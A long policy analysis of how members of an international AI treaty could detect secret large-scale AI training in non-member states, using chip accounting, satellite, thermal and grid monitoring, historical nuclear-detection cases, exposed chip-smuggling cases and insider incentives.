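| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | a slower type, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM from Samsung that Huawei had stockpiled, and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

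About a third of these chips use foreign memory, for which Samsung and other suppliers have sales records. If South Korea were a member, those records would help set an upper limit on how many such chips Huawei could have made. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile this year. After that, foreign records will be less useful for estimating its output.

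Members could still estimate production from the factories themselves. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, relies heavily on imported lithography machines, so the countries that sold them know roughly how many wafers it could process. But they would not know its yield, the share of chips that work. If that made their estimate of Huawei's 2026 output wrong by 20%, the error would be about 176,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill more than four 40,000-chip facilities.

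Members would know even less about where the chips went. A chip that a Chinese factory sells to a Chinese customer doesn't cross a border, and no member's customs service or courts can demand the invoice. Members can use chip accounting to estimate roughly how fast China is adding computing power and to detect a sudden expansion, but not to determine whether 40,000 H100-equivalents are in a commercial data centre or a secret one.

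China's output may not stay small. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. A 1% error in counting China's output would then be larger than a 40,000-chip programme, as a 1% error in the world total already is.

### Whether the chip-making states join

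Accounting would work best if the United States, China and the main suppliers all joined, which is the aim of the MIRI draft. Every state outside the treaty would then have to import its chips. Members could count new chips from the factory onwards, and would mainly be uncertain about those that non-parties had acquired earlier. That older stock would shrink as chips failed, though many would run for years. For a Gulf state with a few large, well-documented purchases, the remaining uncertainty might be thousands of chips, which is small enough for the count to be useful.

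If China alone stayed out, members could still apply the same method to every state that imports chips. They would have to assume that China could equip a secret programme from its own production and might also supply other non-parties. Chinese exports would make the balance less reliable for those states, because members would no longer control all the chips those states could buy.

The method would largely fail if the United States stayed out. Members would lose the records of Nvidia, Google, AMD and the American cloud companies that own most of the world's chips. The Netherlands and South Korea could still provide their companies' records, but both would hesitate to report on American customers under a treaty that Washington had rejected. Taiwan would have even more reason to hesitate because it relies on American military support. It also could not easily join, since most governments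 do not recognise it as a state. However, the IAEA has long inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities under separate arrangements.

Members would then have to estimate American chip stocks from company accounts and press reports, as Epoch does now. A classified government purchase of 40,000 chips would not appear in those sources.

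## Finding data centres without the host state's consent

Treaty members who counted chips might learn that 40,000 were missing, but they would still have to find the building that held them. If the non-member state hosting it refused to help, they would have to recognise the building by its appearance, heat or electricity use.

### Which methods need permission

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the physical detection methods by the permission they need. Satellites need no permission, aircraft and drones need access to the state's airspace, and electricity monitoring needs the cooperation of the utility that owns the meters. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) counts energy monitoring among the methods a country can use on its own, but only because the paper includes grid data obtained through espionage.

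Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side. In March 2025, environmental campaigners commissioned a flight over Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee. The photographs showed 35 gas turbines, although the company's permits covered only 15, and xAI later removed the extra ones. American airspace was open to the campaigners, but a non-party could refuse such a flight, so members would depend mainly on satellites.

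Other sensors add little to a search. The distinctive network traffic of a training run stays inside the data centre, so intercepting the centre's outside connections reveals little of it. Instruments that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion about one building but can't be used to search a country.

### What analysts look for in satellite images

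Most public work uses commercial images taken in visible light. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The chips produce so much heat that rows of cooling units with fans stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a line beside it. A nearby substation lowers the voltage of power from the grid.

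The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long used satellite images to study nuclear sites, gives similar guidance in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. It adds that a large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. Analysts can identify most of the important features when each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground, but they need sharper images to count the small fans on some cooling units. Designs also vary by country. Substations in China and the Gulf are often indoors, so an analyst trained on American sites could miss them.

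Satellites can detect a data centre's construction more easily than its operation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2, with 10-metre pixels, can show land being cleared. Sharper images then show the foundations, frame, roof and cooling equipment. Those taken before the roof goes on may also show how the rows of computer racks will fit inside.

The Federation of American Scientists used such images to check the progress of a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed that the builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steelwork did not seem close to complete until August.

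The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Members that photographed a whole country every three months would have about seven chances to notice one being built. They could also search archived images, which a non-party could not erase, for sites built before the treaty.

Finding a data centre is much harder than monitoring one whose location is known. The Federation of American Scientists considers visible-light images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Epoch usually learns of a site from a news report, a company announcement or a database, and then looks for it in images. For instance, after The New York Times alerted it to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked over Madison County, noticed a large area of cleared land and recognised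 buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

The price of satellite images would not be the main obstacle for a government. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, covering the United Arab Emirates once would cost roughly $1.2 million, and covering China once would cost about $140 million. Clouds would hide some areas, and analysts would have to choose which of a very large number of buildings to examine more closely.

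### From cooling fans to chips

Once analysts have found a data centre, they can estimate its power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI uses this formula:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computers use, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. Epoch estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, close to the figure of about 212 MW calculated from the cooling-water flow listed in a permit.

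Results are usually less exact. Epoch calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors are larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, so its model estimated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for one building.

Analysts must then convert power into computing capacity, which depends on the type of chip inside. Epoch AI usually infers the type from the owner's recent purchases. Figures for three sites, from Epoch's database and its entries *Google Omaha* and *Huawei Horinger*, show how much the type of chip affects the result.

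| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |
| Google Omaha, United States | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.2 kW |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |

If analysts had measured the power at Horinger but assumed the same hardware as at Colossus 2, not knowing that the chips were Huawei's, they would have estimated 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. That error is larger than the usual error in the power estimate. If a non-party hid its purchases, the type of chip could easily be the main uncertainty.

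The building might also contain no AI chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones, which store files and run websites. Members could list large data centres in a non-party, but would need chip records or informants to learn which ones contained AI chips.

### How much the public maps depend on documents

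Epoch's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The figure was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The database now includes 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. Governments have better satellites and more analysts than a non-profit research group, so they could presumably find more.

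Epoch's database is missing roughly half the world's AI computing capacity, even though few owners are trying to hide theirs. Epoch warns that its search may miss many data centres below 100 MW, and a site with 40,000 H100s would draw only about 64 MW.

Most of the sites in the database are in the United States. In September, only three of its 86 sites were in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps the same data, attributes this imbalance to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building.

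The United States is well covered partly because its local governments publish many documents. A data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their capacity. The generators often have to be able to run the whole site, so their total capacity gives a rough figure for its peak power. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Companies publish details too. Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, published both the site's power capacity and its number of chips. Epoch's six sources on the site's power gave figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

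A closed state would publish little of this. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives some idea of what analysts could still do. Epoch's entry for the site relies on satellite images, the cooling model, company disclosures, and information about the supply and efficiency of Huawei's chips. Unlike the entry for Omaha, it cites no regulatory filings. The estimate is still usable, partly because the cooling model is built from product specifications and can be applied to similar equipment anywhere.

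A secret site would have no company disclosures. If members knew where it was and could see its cooling equipment, they could probably estimate its computing capacity to within a factor of three or four, given the errors in estimating its power and chip type. Finding it would be harder, because the announcements, news reports and permits that lead Epoch to most sites would not exist. Epoch's 46% is therefore weak evidence of how much of a secretive state's computing members could find.

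The IAEA also has a satellite imagery team, but it uses the images to check what states have told it and to plan inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly predicts that images of hidden data centres would be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Members could not inspect sites in a non-party state, so they would have to rely on images that an inspector would treat as a starting point.

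### The sizes at which detection fails

Koopmanschap and Barten judge each method at four facility sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. They consider both unconcealed sites and sites that their owners actively conceal.

| Method | Owner conceals the site? | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | no | works | works | fails | fails |
| Satellites | yes | partly | fails | fails | fails |
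| Aircraft | no | works | works | partly | fails |
| Aircraft | yes | partly | fails | fails | fails |
| Electricity records | no | works | partly | partly | fails |
| Electricity records | yes | partly | fails | fails | fails |

Cooling equipment explains the satellite results. A facility of 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat, usually through large cooling towers or chiller plants that are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

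A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, with air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Sharper images would not help much in finding either, since neither looks unusual from outside.

Large data centres do not always have visible cooling. Epoch notes that Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Amazon was not trying to hide anything. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

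The claim that satellites can reliably find facilities above 10 MW comes from one test. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that sorts images into data centres and other buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four small sites are too few to establish where detection begins to fail. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's limit could be anywhere in that range, or it might miss some sites above 10 MW in a larger test. The untested range matters for a treaty because a two-year run of 10^26 FLOP would fall within it, taking about 4,000 H100s that draw 4 MW before cooling.

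A search needs a low false-positive rate as well as a high detection rate. If a country had a million buildings large enough to check, and a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have a thousand false leads to examine and could not visit any of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure depends on a single piece of open research. They suggest that intelligence agencies might find smaller sites, and that combining independent methods would improve the odds. But they conclude that members could not rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. That range includes the 40,000 H100s needed for a two-year run of 10^27 FLOP. Satellites could therefore give members reasonable confidence about large sites that a non-party builds openly, but not about a state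 determined to hide one.

### Whether heat would reveal a hidden site

An owner may be able to disguise a data centre, but its computers still turn their electricity into heat. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues called infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centres because this heat is difficult to mask. Ten thousand H100s would give off 10 MW day and night, while a 2,000-square-metre roof above them would receive about 2 MW of sunlight at noon. However, most of the computers' heat leaves in moving air or water, and a thermal camera mainly measures surface temperatures.

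Commercial thermal images have become much sharper. The American satellite Landsat-8 has thermal pixels 100 metres across, larger than many data centres. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, can reach 3.5 metres. SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that a future group of satellites could photograph the same place up to 20 times a day.

Repeated thermal images could show when a known building starts operating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day, because data centres run their chips constantly. But many industrial plants also run around the clock, and SatVu proposes to monitor steelworks and cement kilns. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging of data centres to future research. Until someone tests the method on a realistic mixture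 of data centres and factories, members should rely on it only to check buildings they already suspect.

### What electricity records could reveal

Members could find far smaller facilities if they had access to the grid. Parshall studied whether American electricity data would reveal a group of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. With cooling, such a group draws about 26 kilowatts (kW), which is as much as 20 average American households and too much for an ordinary home connection.

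In a commercial building with its own meter, the chips would stand out because they run all the time. Their load factor, which is average power divided by peak power, would be close to 1, while a typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it closes at night. Parshall examined a sample of 796 buildings that used more than 50 kW on average, and only six had a typical load factor above 0.9. About 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kW. If the same share of them had load factors above 0.9, inspectors would have roughly 7,000 buildings to check.

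Parshall is more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten, who think electricity records would not reveal even 100 H100s because so many businesses use a similar amount of power. Parshall's result seems more convincing for chips on their own meter, since it uses measurements of how steady those businesses' loads are. But it depends on inspectors being able to visit the buildings identified from the data.

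Utilities already find hidden loads about as large as that of 16 H100s. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis farms in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 farms at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW. To find them, BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and it eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. In California, Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kW on average, about a seventh of what 16 H100s would need.

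Chips are harder to find behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that a business could hide them if it used at least five times as much power as they did, and counts about 235,000 such places in the United States for a group of 16. Inspectors would have to visit some of these at random. If they always recognised the chips when they saw them, then:

chance of finding at least one group = 1 − (1 − share of places inspected)^(number of groups)

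If a 10^26 run were spread over 130 groups, inspectors making about 2,650 visits a year would cover 2.3% of the possible places in two years and have a 95% chance of finding at least one group. A 10^25 run would need only 13 groups, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so even that many visits is conceivable for a large member state.

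Almost none of this would work in a non-party with a secret programme, because its government could withhold or falsify the records. Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the grid data, and leaves aside sites that generate their own power. A treaty member that sold electricity to such a state could read its own meters at the border, but they would show only the total flow.

Satellite images can recover a small part of this information. At Colossus, the local utility had published that one substation had a capacity of 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that a second substation of about the same size had a similar capacity, which matched the utility's later plans. Such estimates put a rough upper limit on the grid power available to a known site, but they do not show how much power the site uses or what for.

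Grid monitoring is therefore mainly a way for members to check themselves and one another. It could also help with a non-member that only hosts foreign companies, if its government shared its utilities' records in return for access to chips.

### What construction underground or at sea would reveal

Underground data centres would be harder to detect by satellite once they were running, so members would have the best chance of finding them during excavation. Analysts have used commercial satellite images to spot new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, but they already knew that the site was worth watching. Teague and colleagues point out that a state could present the excavation for a data centre as mining or civil engineering. They think a data centre in an ordinary industrial building would be even easier to disguise, because its construction and deliveries would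 attract little attention.

Building at sea would be more conspicuous. Teague and colleagues consider an undersea facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each. A 2 MW pod would be larger than any undersea pod whose operation anyone has independently verified. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar work on pressure-resistant hulls. Their shipyards are large and well known, and satellites could reveal unusual levels of production there.

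The facility would also need heavy power cables from the shore. About 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables of this kind. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help identify any that stop broadcasting. Members could miss a cable that a ship laid before monitoring began or during ordinary commercial work. Even so, Teague and colleagues expect members to be much more likely to find an undersea site through its construction and repairs than through its heat or noise.

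## What spies, defectors and open sources have found, and could find

Satellite analysts usually need someone to tell them where to look. For secret weapons programmes, the tip has often come from a defector, a spy or an exile, and sometimes from the government that was hiding the programme. Those discoveries are the best available guide to how soon treaty members would learn of secret AI work in a country outside the treaty.

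### Ten secret weapons programmes

The delays below run from a government's decision to go ahead, or from the start of construction, until foreign governments learned of the programme. Many of the dates are approximate, and historians still dispute some of them.

| Programme | Position on the relevant treaty | Start | Foreign governments learned | Delay | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
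| Israel, Dimona reactor | no treaty yet | 1955 | late 1960 | over 5 years | a visiting American physicist, then photographs |
| India, first nuclear test | outside | 1972 | May 1974 | about 2 years | the test and India's announcement |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | member | 1973 | October 1989 | about 16 years | a defector |
| South Africa, nuclear bombs | outside | 1974 | August 1977 | about 3 years | Soviet satellite images of a test site |
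| Iraq, uranium enrichment | member | 1982 | mid-1991 | about 9 years | a defector, then inspectors |
| India, tests of 1998 | outside | April 1998 | May 1998 | about a month | the tests and India's announcement |
| Iran, Natanz enrichment plant | member | 2000 or 2001 | 2002 or earlier | up to 2 years | an exile group made it public |
| Syria, reactor | member | about 2001 | early 2007 | about 6 years | photographs obtained by Israeli intelligence |
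| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | member | 2006 or 2007 | 2009 or earlier | up to 3 years | Western intelligence |
| North Korea, enrichment plant | withdrawn party | 2009 | November 2010 | about 18 months | North Korea showed it to American visitors |

At least half of these programmes stayed hidden for more than two years, and 40,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in two years. A non-party that hid its programme for as long as Syria did could spend two years building a data centre and then complete two such runs.

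Foreign governments took no longer to find outsiders' programmes than those of treaty members. The two longest delays were for the Soviet Union and Iraq, which were breaking treaties and had strong reason to hide their programmes. But in three of the five cases outside a treaty, other governments learned of the programme because the state itself told them. An outsider breaks no promise and may want the prestige of announcing its success. If a state outside an AI treaty did the same, members would learn about its model after training had finished.

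Several governments saw a nuclear site before they understood what it was for. American spy planes photographed the digging at Dimona in 1958, according to an analyst who worked on the pictures, but Washington did not follow it up. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* recounts that American scientists visited the reactor after its discovery in 1960, and that its director told them it would give Israel experience for a future nuclear power programme. American satellites also photographed the Syrian reactor, but Syria had enclosed it in a plain, box-shaped building, and the United States learned what it was from Israel. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations* counts it among the major programmes that American agencies missed entirely.

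The historians Avner Cohen and Bill Burr, quoted in the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, think that if the United States had found the Dimona site a year or two earlier, pressure on the French and Norwegian suppliers might have ended the project. An AI programme that depends on imported chips would be similarly vulnerable to pressure on its suppliers in its first year or two, but much less so once the chips had been delivered.

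Treaty members who confronted a non-party with evidence would also risk losing the source that produced it, as happened with India's nuclear tests. In 1995, American satellites spotted preparations at India's test site, and the US ambassador showed Indian officials a photograph to persuade them to stop. India stopped, but it also learned what the satellites could see. Before the 1998 tests, Indian engineers worked mostly at night and put equipment back in place by morning, and the United States had no warning.

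### Programmes missing from the table

The table cannot include programmes that no foreign government ever found, so it understates how well states keep secrets. South Africa's nuclear programme is a near example. Other governments knew about its test site from 1977, but they learned how many bombs it had built only in 1993, when President de Klerk announced that there had been six, all already dismantled. If he had said nothing, other governments might still be guessing the number.

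The table also leaves out quiet successes. Taiwan's attempt to build a bomb ended in 1988 after the deputy head of its nuclear research institute, who had been passing information to the CIA for years, left for the United States. Other cases of this kind may still be classified. Some delays in the table may also be too long, because governments sometimes don't disclose what they know. In 2021, private researchers found Chinese missile silos in commercial satellite images. The political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg suggest in Good Authority that the US government had probably known about the silos already and stayed silent to protect its sources.

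A better test would score every estimate an agency made, including the dull ones. Alex Bollfrass did this for American, British and German intelligence on nuclear programmes during the Cold War. Bollfrass reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European services were wrong half the time. However, an agency could score above 90% and still miss several of the few countries with the most to hide. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. If intelligence on AI follows the same pattern, treaty members will be surprised much more often than they raise a false alarm.

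Some of the other patterns that Bollfrass found are discouraging for anyone watching a non-party:

- Agencies did worse on large and complicated programmes, especially in countries that also produced nuclear energy. A country with a big commercial AI industry would pose the same problem.
- Stricter international inspections went with better estimates, even where inspectors saw only declared sites. A non-party would have no inspections.
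- Agencies did worse on programmes that imported a lot, although foreign supply chains ought to be easier to follow. British and American intelligence watched A. Q. Khan buying equipment for Pakistan and still underestimated its progress.

The last of these is a warning against relying too heavily on chip records. It is not conclusive, because nuclear smugglers could buy parts from hundreds of engineering firms, whereas only a few companies make advanced AI chips.

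Intelligence agencies have also been better at predicting what a country would eventually be able to do than when it would do it. According to a listing by the National Security Archive, a declassified American estimate from 1964 predicted India's bomb but not Israel's. India's test ten years later still came as a surprise. Members of an AI treaty could probably tell which non-parties were able to train a frontier model, but they would find it harder to tell whether a country had already started training one or would wait until the next year.

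### The false alarm in Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and already had chemical and biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. An American-led team then searched the country and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

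The evidence that Iraq had banned weapons programmes came from the same kinds of source that had exposed real programmes elsewhere. An Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. In 2011, he admitted he had made them up. The CIA thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had ordered were for centrifuges, while specialists at the US Department of Energy thought, correctly, that they were for rockets. Documents describing a purchase of uranium from Niger were forged.

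Analysts had missed Iraq's real enrichment programme before 1991, and that embarrassment probably made them more willing to believe that Iraq had started another. Iraq's past deceptions also made its denials worthless as evidence, even though they were now mostly true.

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by March 2003 IAEA inspectors there had identified the Niger documents as forgeries and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States went to war anyway, but the inspectors' findings were available beforehand. If members of an AI treaty made a similar mistake about a non-party's programme, they would have no inspectors there to correct it. The evidence would also be more ambiguous, since a large order of AI chips could be for a bank, a weather service or a forbidden training run.

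### Chips that journalists and officials have exposed

American export controls have given companies in China a reason to conceal advanced chips, and since 2025 journalists and officials have exposed several hidden stocks. In the clearest example, Bloomberg News found in November 2026 that a company had pledged a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). Documents filed with Chinese regulators included the rack's serial number, which identified it as a GB300 NVL72, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The site is linked to Huang, a former chief executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported far more Nvidia processors than Nvidia could later find at Megaspeed's sites. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan,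 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the rack to its manufacturer, Gigabyte.

A GB300 rack contains 72 chips and has roughly the computing power of 180 H100s. No satellite could have picked it out, so financial records can reveal much smaller amounts of hardware than images can. Financial records are also slow to bring hardware to light. A second company described another Blackwell server at the same site in loan documents in late 2025, about a year before Bloomberg's report.

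Bloomberg also reviewed construction plans for the data centre. Slashdot's *Chinese Data Center Tied to Alice Huang* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's finding that Chinese chips could hardly have delivered the planned computing power from the planned electricity supply. Huawei's chips need much more power than Nvidia's for the same performance, so if a planning document gives both computing power and electricity supply, members could guess the type of chip before any arrived.

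The US government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its routine monitoring for diverted chips flagged suspicious activity. The Jerusalem Post's *US investigates Nvidia partner Megaspeed over China spy suspicions* reports that investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company in May 2025, and that they and Singapore's police inspected Megaspeed in June. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful, and the investigation continues. Investigators could take these steps because the seller was American and Singapore cooperated.

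Reporters have used ownership and purchasing records in the same way. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two Nvidia customers in California had Chinese owners. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes purchases by universities that the United States had blacklisted.

The evidence about DeepSeek is harder to assess. In late 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company was training models on thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips. Dealers had allegedly dismantled servers, moved them through customs under false pretences and reassembled them in China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom" data centres, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. In February 2026, a senior American official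 told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew, according to Arab News's version of the story. This may be the only case here that came from secret intelligence, and other governments cannot check it.

Most of these discoveries began with a sale, a loan or a company register. Owning the chips was legal in China, so the Shanghai companies had little reason to leave them out of a loan application. A defence ministry with a classified budget does not need a bank loan, and none of the cases exposed a secret government programme. The cases are good evidence that treaty members could track a commercial AI industry abroad, but they provide almost no evidence about whether members could track AI development in a closed state.

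### Publications, careers and released models

In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had made about uranium. He found none, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded, correctly, that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it in April. Soviet spies had already sent Moscow a British report on the subject the previous autumn.

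His inference depended on physicists having published freely until then. AI companies have already stopped describing much of their best work, mainly to protect it from competitors. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, hardware or training compute. Members would therefore learn little from one company's silence, but they would learn more if dozens of academics in one country, working on the same topic, all stopped publishing within a few months.

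Members could also look for signs of a secret project in researchers' careers. Researchers might leave well-known companies for an obscure institute, delete their online profiles or stop attending conferences abroad. Few people can lead frontier research, so a list of those to follow would be manageable. But these signs also have innocent explanations. In March 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports, which a company might do to hide such a project or to keep rivals from hiring its staff.

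A finished model is evidence of the computing power used to make it. If a company known to have 5,000 H100s released a model that seemed to need 50,000, members would have reason to look for more chips. The estimate would be rough, because better methods reduce the number of chips needed, and a developer can use less computing power by training its model on the answers of another company's model. The time between releases is also evidence. The Business Times reports that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. If a company lost that access and kept releasing models at the same pace, members might suspect that it had other chips.

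Developers can make such checks harder. The official who spoke about DeepSeek expected the company to remove technical traces of American chips from its model. DeepSeek also withheld the model from American chipmakers, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, although Reuters could not establish why. A government that trained a model for its own use would not have to release it.

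### Insiders, and what members could offer them

A closed state can stop its researchers from publishing and its companies from borrowing, but it still needs people to do the work. The National Academies' 2005 report *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* calls human intelligence the surest way to find a hidden nuclear stockpile. It says insiders should be even more useful for detecting secret production, which involves far more people. South Africa's nuclear weapons programme employed about 1,000 people in all, and no more than 300 at any one time.

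Frontier AI has needed teams of a similar size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted 287 contributors named in the technical report for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists mostly omit the people who build and maintain data centres.

If each insider has the same small chance of talking in a given year, and each decides independently, then:

chance that at least one talks = 1 − (1 − chance for each person)^(number of people)

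| Yearly chance for each person | 1,000 people | 300 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | 95% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 26% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |

The result depends almost entirely on the chance that any one person will disclose the programme, which nobody knows and governments work hard to reduce. The Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands of people, but 16 years passed before a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain with a full account. Many of the staff did not know the programme's real purpose, and those who did had families in the Soviet Union. For a closed state, the bottom row of the table may be too optimistic.

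Automation would also move a programme towards the right-hand column. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that personnel-based methods will weaken as AI takes over engineering and research, although people would still have to build the sites and give the orders. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) raises the same concern about nuclear weapons programmes, where AI might replace some of the experts a state now has to recruit and keep quiet.

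Members could try to make insiders more likely to talk. The National Academies describe "societal verification", in which each state makes it a crime to work on a forbidden programme, requires people to report one and guarantees immunity to those who do. A non-party would pass no such laws, but members could apply theirs to their own citizens abroad. This would matter in a country that hires much of its technical staff from elsewhere. A foreign engineer working in the Gulf, for example, can fly home and talk, with much less to fear than a North Korean.

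Money is another incentive. Wasil and colleagues point to the American financial regulator, the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch paid $415 million. A non-party would pay no penalties, so members would have to fund the rewards themselves. Even very large rewards would cost little compared with 40,000 H100s.

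Asylum may matter more than money to potential informants. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave a British newspaper photographs of the plant in 1986. Israeli agents lured him to Rome, drugged him and took him back to Israel, where he spent 18 years in prison. Anyone who remembers that case will want protection before speaking, probably for relatives too. Members could agree in advance which of them would take such people in and how they could make contact safely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to work, but it assumes some cooperation from the country being checked. Without that cooperation, members could not arrange the regular private meetings with staff that such schemes rely on.

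Rewards and asylum also attract liars, as Curveball showed, so members should ask for evidence they can check. An insider who photographed the serial numbers on a few server racks would let members trace the racks through the manufacturers' records, as Bloomberg did with the rack in Shanghai. Training logs or samples of a model's output would also help. Members should give much less weight to a witness who offers only a story about a secret laboratory.

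### Interception, hacking and purchases abroad

Members with strong intelligence services could also intercept messages or break into computers. A project that needs chips, power and several hundred staff generates many messages between ministries, builders and suppliers. Cyber operations could in principle reveal more than any other remote method, because someone inside a data centre's network might see the training run. According to a 2025 report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, spies could steal or watch models even in the most advanced American data centres. Sites in other countries are unlikely to be much safer unless a government cuts them off from outside networks, which a secret programme with no customers to serve could do fairly easily.

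*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap and widely available but also flood analysts with disinformation and noise, so human agents will become more important. That seems plausible for treaty members too. A non-party could easily generate fake staff messages and purchase orders for data centres that did not exist, and members would need an insider to tell them which were real.

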